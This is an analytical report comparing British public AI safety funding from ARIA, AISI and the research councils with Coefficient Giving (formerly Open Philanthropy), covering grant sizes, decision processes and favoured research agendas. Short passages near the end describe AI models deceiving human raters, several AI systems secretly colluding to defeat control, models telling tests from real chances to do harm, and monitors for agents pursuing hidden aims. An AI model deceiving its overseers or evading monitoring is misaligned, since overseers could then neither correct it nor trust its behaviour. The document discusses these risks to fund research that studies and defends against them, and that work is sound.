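ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI is the largest sum a British public body has announced for a single AI safety programme. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $352 million to AI safety, or about £263 million at $1.34 to the pound. That is more than the total of about £227 million announced since 2020 for the research councils' three programmes on trust, ARIA's two programmes and AISI's three grant schemes.

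Coefficient Giving pays for work all over the world, so its size does not prove that it dominates in Britain.

### How large is its share?

Open Philanthropy's staff investigate projects and recommend grants. Most of the money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people for the field. The description does not mention AI policy, so the totals may leave out some of that work.

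Other counts for 2024 are much lower. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million that year. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, found about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight. The three figures probably differ mostly because each covers a different range of work. The Alignment Project launched with £15 million (about $20 million), which is more than Open Philanthropy gave to similar research in all of 2024 by the narrowest count.

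Estimates of Open Philanthropy's share of all private funding vary too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists 11 funders that together gave about $550 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy gave $400 million of that, or just over 70%.

The digest's $400 million is the sum of published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. Some of the other figures are rougher. The figure for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund appears to be the $30 million it had raised divided by the three years it had existed. Longview's figure of over $60 million comes from a post by a member of its staff, although Longview has elsewhere reported directing over $50 million for all its causes. The list leaves out governments, AI companies' own research and any grants that Open Philanthropy did not publish. It also counts some money twice, because some of the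 funders give to each other.

The grantmaker has described its share only as "concentrated". Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before the change of name, estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That would imply $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which the grantmaker's own $168 million would have been 22% to 37%, far below the share that the digest suggests for the following year. The comparison with climate is rough, and the grantmaker may have counted more donors and a wider range of work. Still, "dominance" could mean anything from a quarter of the money to nearly three-quarters.

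Coefficient Giving's share may be about to fall even as its spending grows. The digest's expected figures for 2026 total almost $1.8 billion, of which Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is about 56%. Of the rest, $350 million is expected from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview's figure is a guess that the compilers made by doubling the $177 million rise in the total on its website in the first half of the year.

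### Open Philanthropy's grants in Britain

Open Philanthropy has paid for British work on AI since at least 2017. The totals below cover grants to British research and training groups, but not to the advisers Longview and Founders Pledge. They are minimums because they omit some grants, including those that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received in October 2024 and May 2025.

| Year of award | At least | Recipients |
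|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.0 million | Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford |
| 2018 | $12.3 million | FHI |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | GovAI |
| 2021 | $6.1 million | FHI, GovAI |
| 2022 | $0.5 million | GovAI and a training programme in London |
| 2023 | $3.2 million | GovAI, London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) |
| 2024 | $3.5 million | GovAI |
| January to June 2025 | $14.3 million | GovAI, University of Oxford, LISA, Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) |

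These grants total about $42 million. Another $5.9 million is harder to assign to a year, and some of it may belong in 2019, for which the table has no entry. That $5.9 million includes about $1 million for a summer research programme in Cambridge and $517,693 for Cambridge researchers to build a test of AI agents. The total is therefore at least $48 million, or a little over £36 million.

The largest of these grants went to FHI, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future until Oxford closed it in 2024. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the institute could receive up to £13.4 million over three years from July 2018, and Open Philanthropy had committed $12.3 million of this when it published the award. The institute also worked on engineered diseases and other dangers, so not all of the money was for AI. Longview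 received a larger grant of almost $16 million in 2024, but that money paid for its operations as an adviser.

The largest recent research grant is also in Oxford. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records £4.25 million over four years from March 2025 for students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics to do technical work that could help governments regulate AI. This award is slightly larger than the whole first phase of AISI's systemic safety grants, which supported 20 projects.

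A search for British recipients would miss two Open Philanthropy payments that benefited British researchers, because the money went through American organisations. Open Philanthropy paid GovAI's $450,000 grant in 2020 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, and paid for the Cambridge test through Cambridge in America.

The British share of Open Philanthropy's giving is hard to estimate because a few awards can change it so much. The grants in the table for the first half of 2025 equal about 4% of its commitments for the whole year. But in Open Philanthropy's list of 25 AI grants from around February 2025, three grants to clearly British recipients make up almost a third of the money, and Oxford's award alone makes up nearly a fifth.

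### Which British groups depend on it?

GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI and trains people to do the same work, has the longest unbroken record of Open Philanthropy grants. It received at least one every year from 2020 to 2025, for a total of at least $15.8 million. Most of this was general support, which an organisation can spend as it thinks best.

LISA runs a research centre and shared workspace in London. It has received about $3.4 million in Open Philanthropy grants since November 2023, including £1.27 million in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. If that money stopped, LISA would have to find another donor or raise its charges to the groups that use its space, which could affect organisations with no Open Philanthropy grant of their own.

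ARENA, which trains engineers to work on alignment, received £845,790 in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. A British public research grant could not easily replace this money, because ARENA mainly trains people.

The grants do not show what share of each group's income they provide. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that organisations which can take money from Good Ventures often get 80% of their funding from it, but this is a general impression of the field, not a figure for Britain. The University of Oxford, by contrast, would survive the loss of any AI grant, though the researchers on that grant might not keep their jobs.

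### The British streams side by side

British funding has no single centre. The table gives the main streams, with private sums converted from dollars. It leaves out the Leverhulme Trust's £10 million for its Cambridge centre and direct gifts from individuals.

| Stream | Sum | Years | Yearly average | Size of award | Who could lead | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research councils: three programmes on trust | £77.6m announced | Mid-2020 to early 2028 | £10m | About £200,000 to £31m | Mainly universities and approved research organisations | Expert panels, and a consortium for many smaller awards |
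| ARIA: Safeguarded AI | £59m announced | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | £17m | About £159,000 for theory; £2.5m to £3.5m planned for cybersecurity | Universities, companies, charities, individuals | Programme director, with the chief executive's approval |
| ARIA: Scaling Trust | £49.8m announced | From 2026 | £17m if it lasts three years | £100,000 to £3m for most work | As above | As above |
| AISI: Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £4m awarded | 2025 to early 2026 | Up to £4m | Up to £200,000 | British organisations of most kinds | AISI, after a review run by UKRI |
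| AISI: Challenge Fund | £5m announced | 2025 | Unknown | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and non-profits in any country | AISI |
| AISI: Alignment Project | £27m awarded, on AISI's account | Early 2026 to early 2028 | £13.5m | £50,000 to £1m | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | Selection board, after AISI staff draw up a shortlist |
| Longview: Frontier AI Fund | £8.3m spent | December 2024 to September 2025 | £11m | £460,000 on average | Organisations anywhere | Longview's staff |
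| Founders Pledge: AI grants from its catastrophic risks fund | £0.7m awarded | 2025 | £0.7m | £37,000 to £187,000 | Organisations anywhere | Founders Pledge's staff |

Each average is the sum divided by the length of the period. Safeguarded AI's £59 million over the three and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2027 averages £16.9 million a year. Actual spending has been slower. ARIA spent £16.9 million on the wider research area in the two years to March 2026, or about £8.5 million a year. To use the remaining £42 million by the end of 2027, it would have to spend about £24 million a year.

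The Alignment Project's £27 million comes to £13.5 million a year if every project lasts two years. Many may be shorter, which would concentrate the spending in 2026. Longview's average is based on only nine months of payments, and its fund was growing quickly.

Four of the public streams are paying for research in 2026: the research councils' programmes, the two at ARIA and the Alignment Project. Their averages add up to about £57 million. This total includes money from companies and foreign donors, and it includes UKRI's and ARIA's contributions to the Alignment Project twice. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion is about £750 million, or 13 times as much. Adding AISI's entire £66 million budget would bring the British total to only about a sixth of Coefficient Giving's.

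Within Britain, however, Open Philanthropy was a large funder but not the dominant one, provided that research on trustworthy AI counts as safety research. On the same averages, the research councils, Safeguarded AI and the systemic grants provided about £31 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy awarded British groups at least £11 million in the first half of that year, though Oxford's share has to last until 2029. If the research councils' programmes and the systemic grants don't count, the public total is only ARIA's £17 million for Safeguarded AI.

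### Who decides, and how fast

A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, decided the amount of GovAI's 2020 grant by combining the judgements of a committee.

The research councils' panels are furthest from Coefficient Giving's model. ARIA is much closer, because its programme directors, like Coefficient Giving's investigators, can back a project that most reviewers might reject. The main difference is that an ARIA programme director works within a published programme, so applicants know what the money is for before they apply.

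Coefficient Giving's best example of its speed is a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. The Alignment Project's grants were no more than £1 million each, and it announced the winners 163 days after its first deadline.

The comparison favours Coefficient Giving because it chose its own example, while AISI had to compare more than 800 proposals. A grantmaker that has already decided it wants someone to start an institute can move quickly once it meets the right person. Public bodies can also move quickly, as UKRI did in its 2023 responsible AI competition.

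Faster grantmaking may also mean less scrutiny. Coefficient Giving says it has shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. That works well if staff identify those grants correctly. Most of its grants of more than $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so it is too early to know whether they do.

### Running costs and projects

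The clearest difference is that Open Philanthropy often gives general support, while British public bodies nearly always pay for a defined project. With general support, GovAI can pay its rent, keep an experienced researcher on staff between projects or respond to a new law. A team with an AISI grant has to do the work described in its application within a year or two.

Coefficient Giving has recently greatly increased this kind of support. It plans to give Redwood Research, an American group that helped develop AI control, more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving's staff encourage groups like these to ask for more, including for computing and higher salaries. The nearest public equivalent in Britain is Responsible AI UK, but UKRI expects it to follow an agreed plan.

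An organisation that receives frequent general support grants from the same donor has flexible money but may not know how much it will have next year. GovAI, for example, received grants in October and November 2024 and in February, May and June 2025. Oxford's four-year grant for a specific programme may be easier to plan around.

Public project grants also depend on other funders to keep the organisation running. A researcher with a government grant from AISI, for example, could work in LISA's building, which Open Philanthropy, an American donor, has helped to pay for.

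### Outside the universities

Open Philanthropy has been willing to build organisations outside universities. Most of GovAI's, LISA's and ARENA's work would be hard to fund through the research councils' large competitions. Coefficient Giving also tries to create new groups. In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find people, especially staff at AI companies, who might start ambitious safety organisations.

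Open Philanthropy is willing to fund people outside universities, but it usually finds its grants through its own research, according to the funder digest. It also accepts applications. In 2025, for example, its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* invited short proposals on AI governance at any time. According to the forum post, Open Philanthropy can easily overlook new groups that need less than $250,000 because it has so much money to give and limited staff.

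AISI's grants suited groups of that size well. The rules were public, and the Alignment Project received proposals from hundreds of institutions. But it opened for applications only once, so a researcher who had a good idea in October 2025 was too late. Open Philanthropy's grants depend more on knowing the staff, but they have no fixed deadline.

### Ministers and donors

British public funding depends on ministers, who can change what a scheme emphasises, as they seemed to do with the Challenge Fund. For a group that depends on Open Philanthropy, the risk is instead that Good Ventures will change its priorities.

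The grantmaker says Good Ventures sometimes turns down opportunities that the grantmaker's own staff consider outstanding, such as funding conservative groups that work on AI policy. It adds that many of its best grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. This makes each outside donation more valuable, because such a group can accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar it raises elsewhere.

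British public money could help in the same way. If a charity wanted no more than half its income from Good Ventures, a £500,000 grant from AISI would let it accept another £500,000 from Good Ventures, so public and philanthropic funding could grow together. However, policy groups may not want money from the government they are trying to influence, and Open Philanthropy's point that the source of a grant affects a group's credibility also applies to government grants.

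The next large source of private money, wealth from AI companies, has its own risks. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth.

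A fall in AI share prices would probably affect Longview's donors too, and might lead companies to give less to the Alignment Project. It would not directly change the budgets of ARIA or UKRI, which the government has planned to March 2030. This is an advantage of public money, though some of the British schemes have been short-lived.

### Is the British pattern really different?

The main evidence for a separate British pattern is public money. Since 2020, organisations under DSIT have started at least eight programmes on trustworthy or safe AI, and no private donor controls any of them. These programmes have also brought in people Open Philanthropy might never have looked for. The systemic grants went to specialists in courts and telecoms networks, and ARIA funded mathematicians whose work had no obvious connection with AI safety.

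British public funders and Open Philanthropy differ only in degree in how much they support university research. Universities lead most of AISI's systemic projects and 16 of ARIA's 22 original theory projects, though they received only 38% of the money ARIA awarded across all fields in 2025–26. Open Philanthropy has given at least $48 million to British research and training groups, and about 55% of it went to work at Oxford and Cambridge. Its funding has shifted away from British universities since FHI's largest grants, and they received only about a quarter of the money in the table from 2022 onwards.

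The Alignment Project also includes American money, some of it from OpenAI. Another partner, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is one of two funds, along with Longview's, that Open Philanthropy has recommended to donors who want someone else to choose their grants. Open Philanthropy describes both funds as independent of it, despite supporting Longview.

Both funders support researchers abroad, so their nationality is a poor guide to where the work happens. The Alignment Project has given grants to researchers in Canada, the United States and Germany, while Open Philanthropy funds researchers in Oxford and London. A British alignment researcher may therefore find an American donor more useful than a British fund that has already chosen its grantees.

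The strongest evidence that British funding doesn't follow a separate pattern is the overlap in people. Open Philanthropy supported Redwood's early research on AI control, which AISI now works on too. Open Philanthropy also funded courses by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, some of whose students went on to work at AISI. This overlap doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy directs AISI, since the field was small and a government hiring experts in 2023 had few other places to look. But the public and private funders may have learned to recognise good research from the same people.

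Geoffrey Irving's move from AISI to Resolution shows how easily researchers can move between the government institute and outside organisations. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* names him as a founder along with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. More of the team's researchers have joined them. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, California, but some of its staff work from London.

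Coefficient Giving has approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million (about £119 million) for Resolution. This is more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded to all 60 of its projects. The British government had created a public alternative to private funding for alignment research, but it did not keep several of the people who ran the Alignment Project. The project's grantees still have their money and their independence from Coefficient Giving, but the former AISI staff turned to Coefficient Giving, already the field's dominant donor, for the next large investment in the same kind of research.

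## Which research agendas the money favours

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists 11 research areas, which the institute's alignment team deliberately chose because it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates" them.

The rest of Britain's public money also goes to different subjects from Coefficient Giving's, though mostly for other reasons. Mathematics and formal verification have the most individual awards, while trustworthy AI and cybersecurity have the largest budgets. Hardly any identifiable public money goes to control or to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

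### Sorting the awards

Each award below counts once, under the question its researchers want to answer. The classification is based on the award's title and any published description, not the scheme's name. For example, a project that measures how an AI system behaves counts as evaluation, but one about a court's use of the system counts as systemic safety. General mathematics for describing systems and proving things about them counts as formal verification and mathematics.

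Some awards are hard to classify. Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" was one of ARIA's theory projects, most of which are plainly mathematics. It counts as alignment theory because Shallow Review, a catalogue of technical AI safety research, describes the learning-theoretic agenda as an attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, both human and artificial, and to define what it means for two of them to be aligned.

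The Oxford project on agents that operate a computer is harder to classify. AISI funded it as systemic safety, but the researchers are studying the agent itself, not an organisation that uses it, so it isn't systemic safety under this rule. Its title includes "Formulations, Evaluations, and Certification". Certification could make it formal verification, but the researchers first have to define and measure the dangers, so it counts as evaluation. Reclassifying it would move at most £200,000 between categories.

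| Subject | ARIA | AISI systemic grants | Alignment Project (10 of 60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification and mathematics | 21 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Systemic safety | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Alignment theory and scalable oversight | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Cybersecurity | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Governance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
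| Total | 36 | 20 | 10 | 66 |

The ARIA column covers its 22 theory projects, eight cybersecurity projects and six teams working on society and law. The society and law teams count as governance because ARIA wanted them to make its systems governable through "representative processes of collective deliberation". The column omits ARIA's software and product teams, most of which would go in the first row.

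Only one of AISI's systemic grants is mainly about cybersecurity. It funds work by Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial College London on ways to run AI models without exposing confidential data. The 15 grants that count as systemic safety vary widely. Carl Macrae at Nottingham is designing ways to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, while a team at Coventry is studying what could go wrong when companies use AI-generated data to develop driverless cars, according to the AI Security Institute.

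The Alignment Project column is the least reliable, because it covers only the ten awards that AISI, its partners or the recipients have described. Three are at Stanford. One funds Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's work on training, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the other two. Benjamin Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. For instance, people may rate a flattering answer highly without wanting an AI that flatters them.

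The other 50 awards probably include some work on control and interpretability, since both were on AISI's list of 11 areas. AISI also pays for some experimental work that is not in the table. Shallow Review lists AISI among the funders of "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training.

### Where the largest sums go

Funders rarely publish the size of each award, so the next table uses programme budgets. The table counts each programme's whole budget under its main subject, so each figure is an upper bound. For example, one of the seven nodes in the research councils' programme on autonomous systems was about verifiability and another about security, but both count here as trustworthy AI.

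| Main subject | Programmes | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | The research councils' three programmes on trust | £77.6m |
| Cybersecurity | ARIA's Scaling Trust and its £20m cybersecurity competition | £69.8m |
| Formal verification and mathematics | The rest of ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £34.6m |
| Alignment, including some control, interpretability and evaluation | Alignment Project | £27m |
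| Governance | Safeguarded AI's work on society and law | £4.4m |
| Systemic safety | 15 AISI grants at the £200,000 limit | £3m |

Alignment gets at most an eighth of the £216 million in this table, while trustworthy AI and cybersecurity together get about two-thirds. Systemic safety ranks second by number of awards but last by total funding, because AISI's grants were small.

The cybersecurity figure depends heavily on how the funding is classified. ARIA's £20 million competition pays teams to protect software with mathematical proofs, so classifying by method would move that money to formal verification and raise that category's total to almost £55 million. Scaling Trust also fits the cybersecurity category only loosely, since one of its planned research centres would look for formal definitions of ideas such as alignment.

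The table leaves out AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund, which has no public list of awards. The fund may have paid for some control research. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reports that one of the fund's four priorities was the design and evaluation of "control protocols", procedures meant to keep an untrustworthy AI from doing harm.

### What Open Philanthropy asked for

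The best comparison is with the call for technical proposals that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran in early 2025. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas in five groups and marks eight as favourites.

| Group in the call | Areas | Favourites | Closest British award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing weaknesses by attacking a system | 5 | 4 | Oxford's work on agents that operate a computer |
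| Deception and other sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | ELLIS Institute's work on test awareness |
| Understanding what happens inside a model | 7 | 1 | None of the 66 |
| Trust based on theory instead of trial and error | 2 | 1 | Bei Jiang's work on very rare failures |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | Van Roy's model of misalignment |

A third of the research areas on Open Philanthropy's technical list concern the internal workings of models, which are not the main subject of any British award in the count. Control evaluations are among the areas Open Philanthropy favours. The list doesn't include formal verification, which leads the British count, or anything like the British work on hospitals and courts. It was never meant to cover everything, since Open Philanthropy had a separate call for AI governance.

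Open Philanthropy and ARIA both cite nuclear power as engineering that people trust because the theory behind it is sound, but they draw different lessons from it. ARIA wanted to prove that a small controller was safe without having to understand the large model that produced it. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to use a large model's internal activity to estimate how often it would do something terrible, even if that was too rare to show up in testing. Open Philanthropy's method could apply to the chatbots that companies already sell, though it would give an estimate rather than a proof.

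The grants broadly match the call. Good Ventures records $1.1 million to Redwood Research, the American group that helped develop AI control, for joint projects with outside researchers. Open Philanthropy also gave $12 million to FAR.AI, a research group that passes the money on. According to *FAR.AI Grant Program*, recipients include Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who is trying to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any human, and Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara, who is building automated tests designed to break a model's alignment.

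Open Philanthropy has always funded more than experiments. It recommended $1,557,000 for Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training data shapes a model. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution supports the kind of work that AISI used to fund.

### Why the subjects differ

The interests of the people in charge best explain ARIA's list. ARIA followed David Dalrymple's plan, which needed a new mathematical language before anything else could work. Six of the 22 theory projects have "category" or "categorical" in their titles, and at least three more use ideas from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. A panel choosing the best AI safety proposals from every field would be unlikely to pick so many from one area of mathematics. ARIA did so because it wanted the researchers to produce a single language together.

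Staff interests influenced the Alignment Project too. The agenda had more detail on subjects AISI's researchers already knew, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. At least five of its 11 areas are branches of mathematics, economics or theoretical computer science. An outside commentator called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

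The same is true of American funders. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". One of its programme officers, Jake Mendel, used to be a researcher at Apollo Research, and he mentors researchers in subjects including interpretability, according to *Coefficient Giving* by MATS, which trains people for AI safety research.

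AISI's security remit probably explains why so few awards are for evaluation. AISI already has staff who test models, and the Alignment Project funded only research on "mitigations", or ways to reduce a danger, so a team that only wanted to measure a danger would have been a poor fit. The ELLIS Institute's project on test awareness meets the condition because the researchers also plan to look for ways to reduce that awareness. The remit also affected the wording of the call. AISI says both of the fund's main questions concern AI actions that threaten "our collective security".

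Universities' strengths also matter, because most British public money goes to or through them. A mathematician needs little more than a salary and time, while experiments on the largest models need far more computing and sometimes access that companies don't give to outsiders. The AI Security Institute recognised this when it offered Alignment Project applicants computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

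AISI's wish to fund neglected areas explains only the Alignment Project. The research councils chose trustworthy AI years earlier, for a different purpose. Ministers want people to trust AI so that they will use it, and they now justify alignment research in the same way. When the UK government announced the first grants, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said: "Trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". A trustworthy AI programme encourages adoption at least as well as a theory of debate does, which may help explain why its budget is nearly three times as large.

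### What public money leaves out

None of the 66 awards is for policy advocacy, and no British scheme in this field appears to fund it. Governments have an obvious reason not to pay groups to lobby them. Policy research does better. ARIA has funded Cullen O'Keefe's project on AI that follows the law, and the Alignment Project accepted policy proposals. Private donors fund work closer to policy decisions, such as Longview's grants to the European groups that helped to draft the EU's code of practice.

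There is only a partial gap in funding for career training. UKRI pays for thousands of doctoral students across all subjects, including those in its AI training centres, and a PhD is still a common way into the field. But a PhD place is of little use to an engineer who wants to move into alignment in a few months. Open Philanthropy's grant to ARENA, which runs courses for such people, fills some of that gap. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals: AI Governance* also offers money for training and mentoring, and is open to applicants anywhere.

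The running costs of small charities are a clearer gap. A charity whose Alignment Project grant pays £150,000 in salaries can claim another £30,000, at the flat rate of 20%, towards rent, accounts and management. If those cost £60,000, it must find the other £30,000 elsewhere or persuade AISI to accept a detailed calculation. It also has to pay its staff before it can claim the money, and it gets nothing for the months between projects. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, by contrast, offered general support to existing research groups and start-up money for new ones. Its two grants to Timaeus were for operating expenses.

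Research on AI welfare, or how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient, gets even less, with no awards in the count. The 50 Alignment Project awards outside the count probably don't cover it either, because that fund was for reducing the danger AI poses to people. Longview's private fund for "digital sentience" supports some of this work, but only its donors see the reports. This is the most fragile of the four areas, because most of the known funding could end if a few donors changed their minds.

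Private money also pays for control research in Britain. London-based Apollo Research has a grant from the AI Safety Fund to build software that monitors AI agents for signs that they are secretly pursuing their own aims. The fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients in the same round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum is an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, so Apollo is getting money from the industry whose products it wants to control.

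### Will the theory arrive in time?

Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, two of the Alignment Project's advisers, are the clearest supporters of long-range theory. Both argue that safety methods need provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason is that training itself will always search for weaknesses in those methods, and Goldwasser's is that attackers will, because AI is an attractive target.

Open Philanthropy made a fuller version of this argument in its 2025 call. Most current methods work only if the AI can't completely outwit the people in charge of it. A clever enough model trained on people's ratings can learn to deceive the raters. Control can fail if several AI systems secretly work together, or if one can tell a test from a real chance to do harm. Experiments on today's models may not reveal these failures, because those models may not be capable of them. Open Philanthropy concluded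 that people would need a more principled theory of AI behaviour before they could trust systems much more capable than themselves.

The call did not prioritise theory. It set a "high bar" for new attempts to align superintelligent AI and for conceptual work on risk. Its only area devoted to theory, on why models carry some lessons over to new situations and not others, was not among those it favoured.

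The main argument against long-range theory is that a theory that needs ten years would probably arrive after the systems it was meant for. In the same call, Open Philanthropy thought AI might be able to do most of today's knowledge-work tasks within a few years. It noted that the best agents could match experts on some jobs that take a few hours but failed at many that take a day. By May 2026 ARIA was citing an agent that had finished a job that might have taken engineers weeks, though one success doesn't mean that agents can do such work reliably.

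Dalrymple acted on a version of this argument when he stopped ARIA's £18 million award, though ARIA kept funding mathematics. When AISI launched the Alignment Project, Geoffrey Irving warned that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", Transformer reported. He meant this as a reason to fund more research, but it is also a reason to ask how soon each project could be useful.

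A new theorem about debate can improve safety only after researchers have tested it on real models and a company has decided to use it. Most Alignment Project grants should end by early 2028, which may be enough time for the first step or two. ARIA's original plan had even more steps between the mathematics and a usable product.

Faster AI could shorten these delays. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, whose researchers had grants from both AISI and Coefficient Giving, used AI to help find ideas and run experiments under their supervision. General models can also write many formal proofs. This helps more with mathematics that people have already stated precisely than with work like Kosoy's or Van Roy's, where the hard part is finding the right definition. A wrong definition could send a great deal of fast AI research in the wrong direction.

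The supporters of theory have the better argument about a small share of the money. Coefficient Giving was already funding experiments on a much larger scale, so in 2025 another £27 million probably added more in areas that few others were funding, even if many of the projects failed. That argument weakened when Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution. It also supports some kinds of theory more than others. Jiang's methods for estimating rare failures could help AISI's testers within a year or two even if nobody ever solves alignment, whereas most of ARIA's category theory will help only if the tools that depend on it are finished and people use them.
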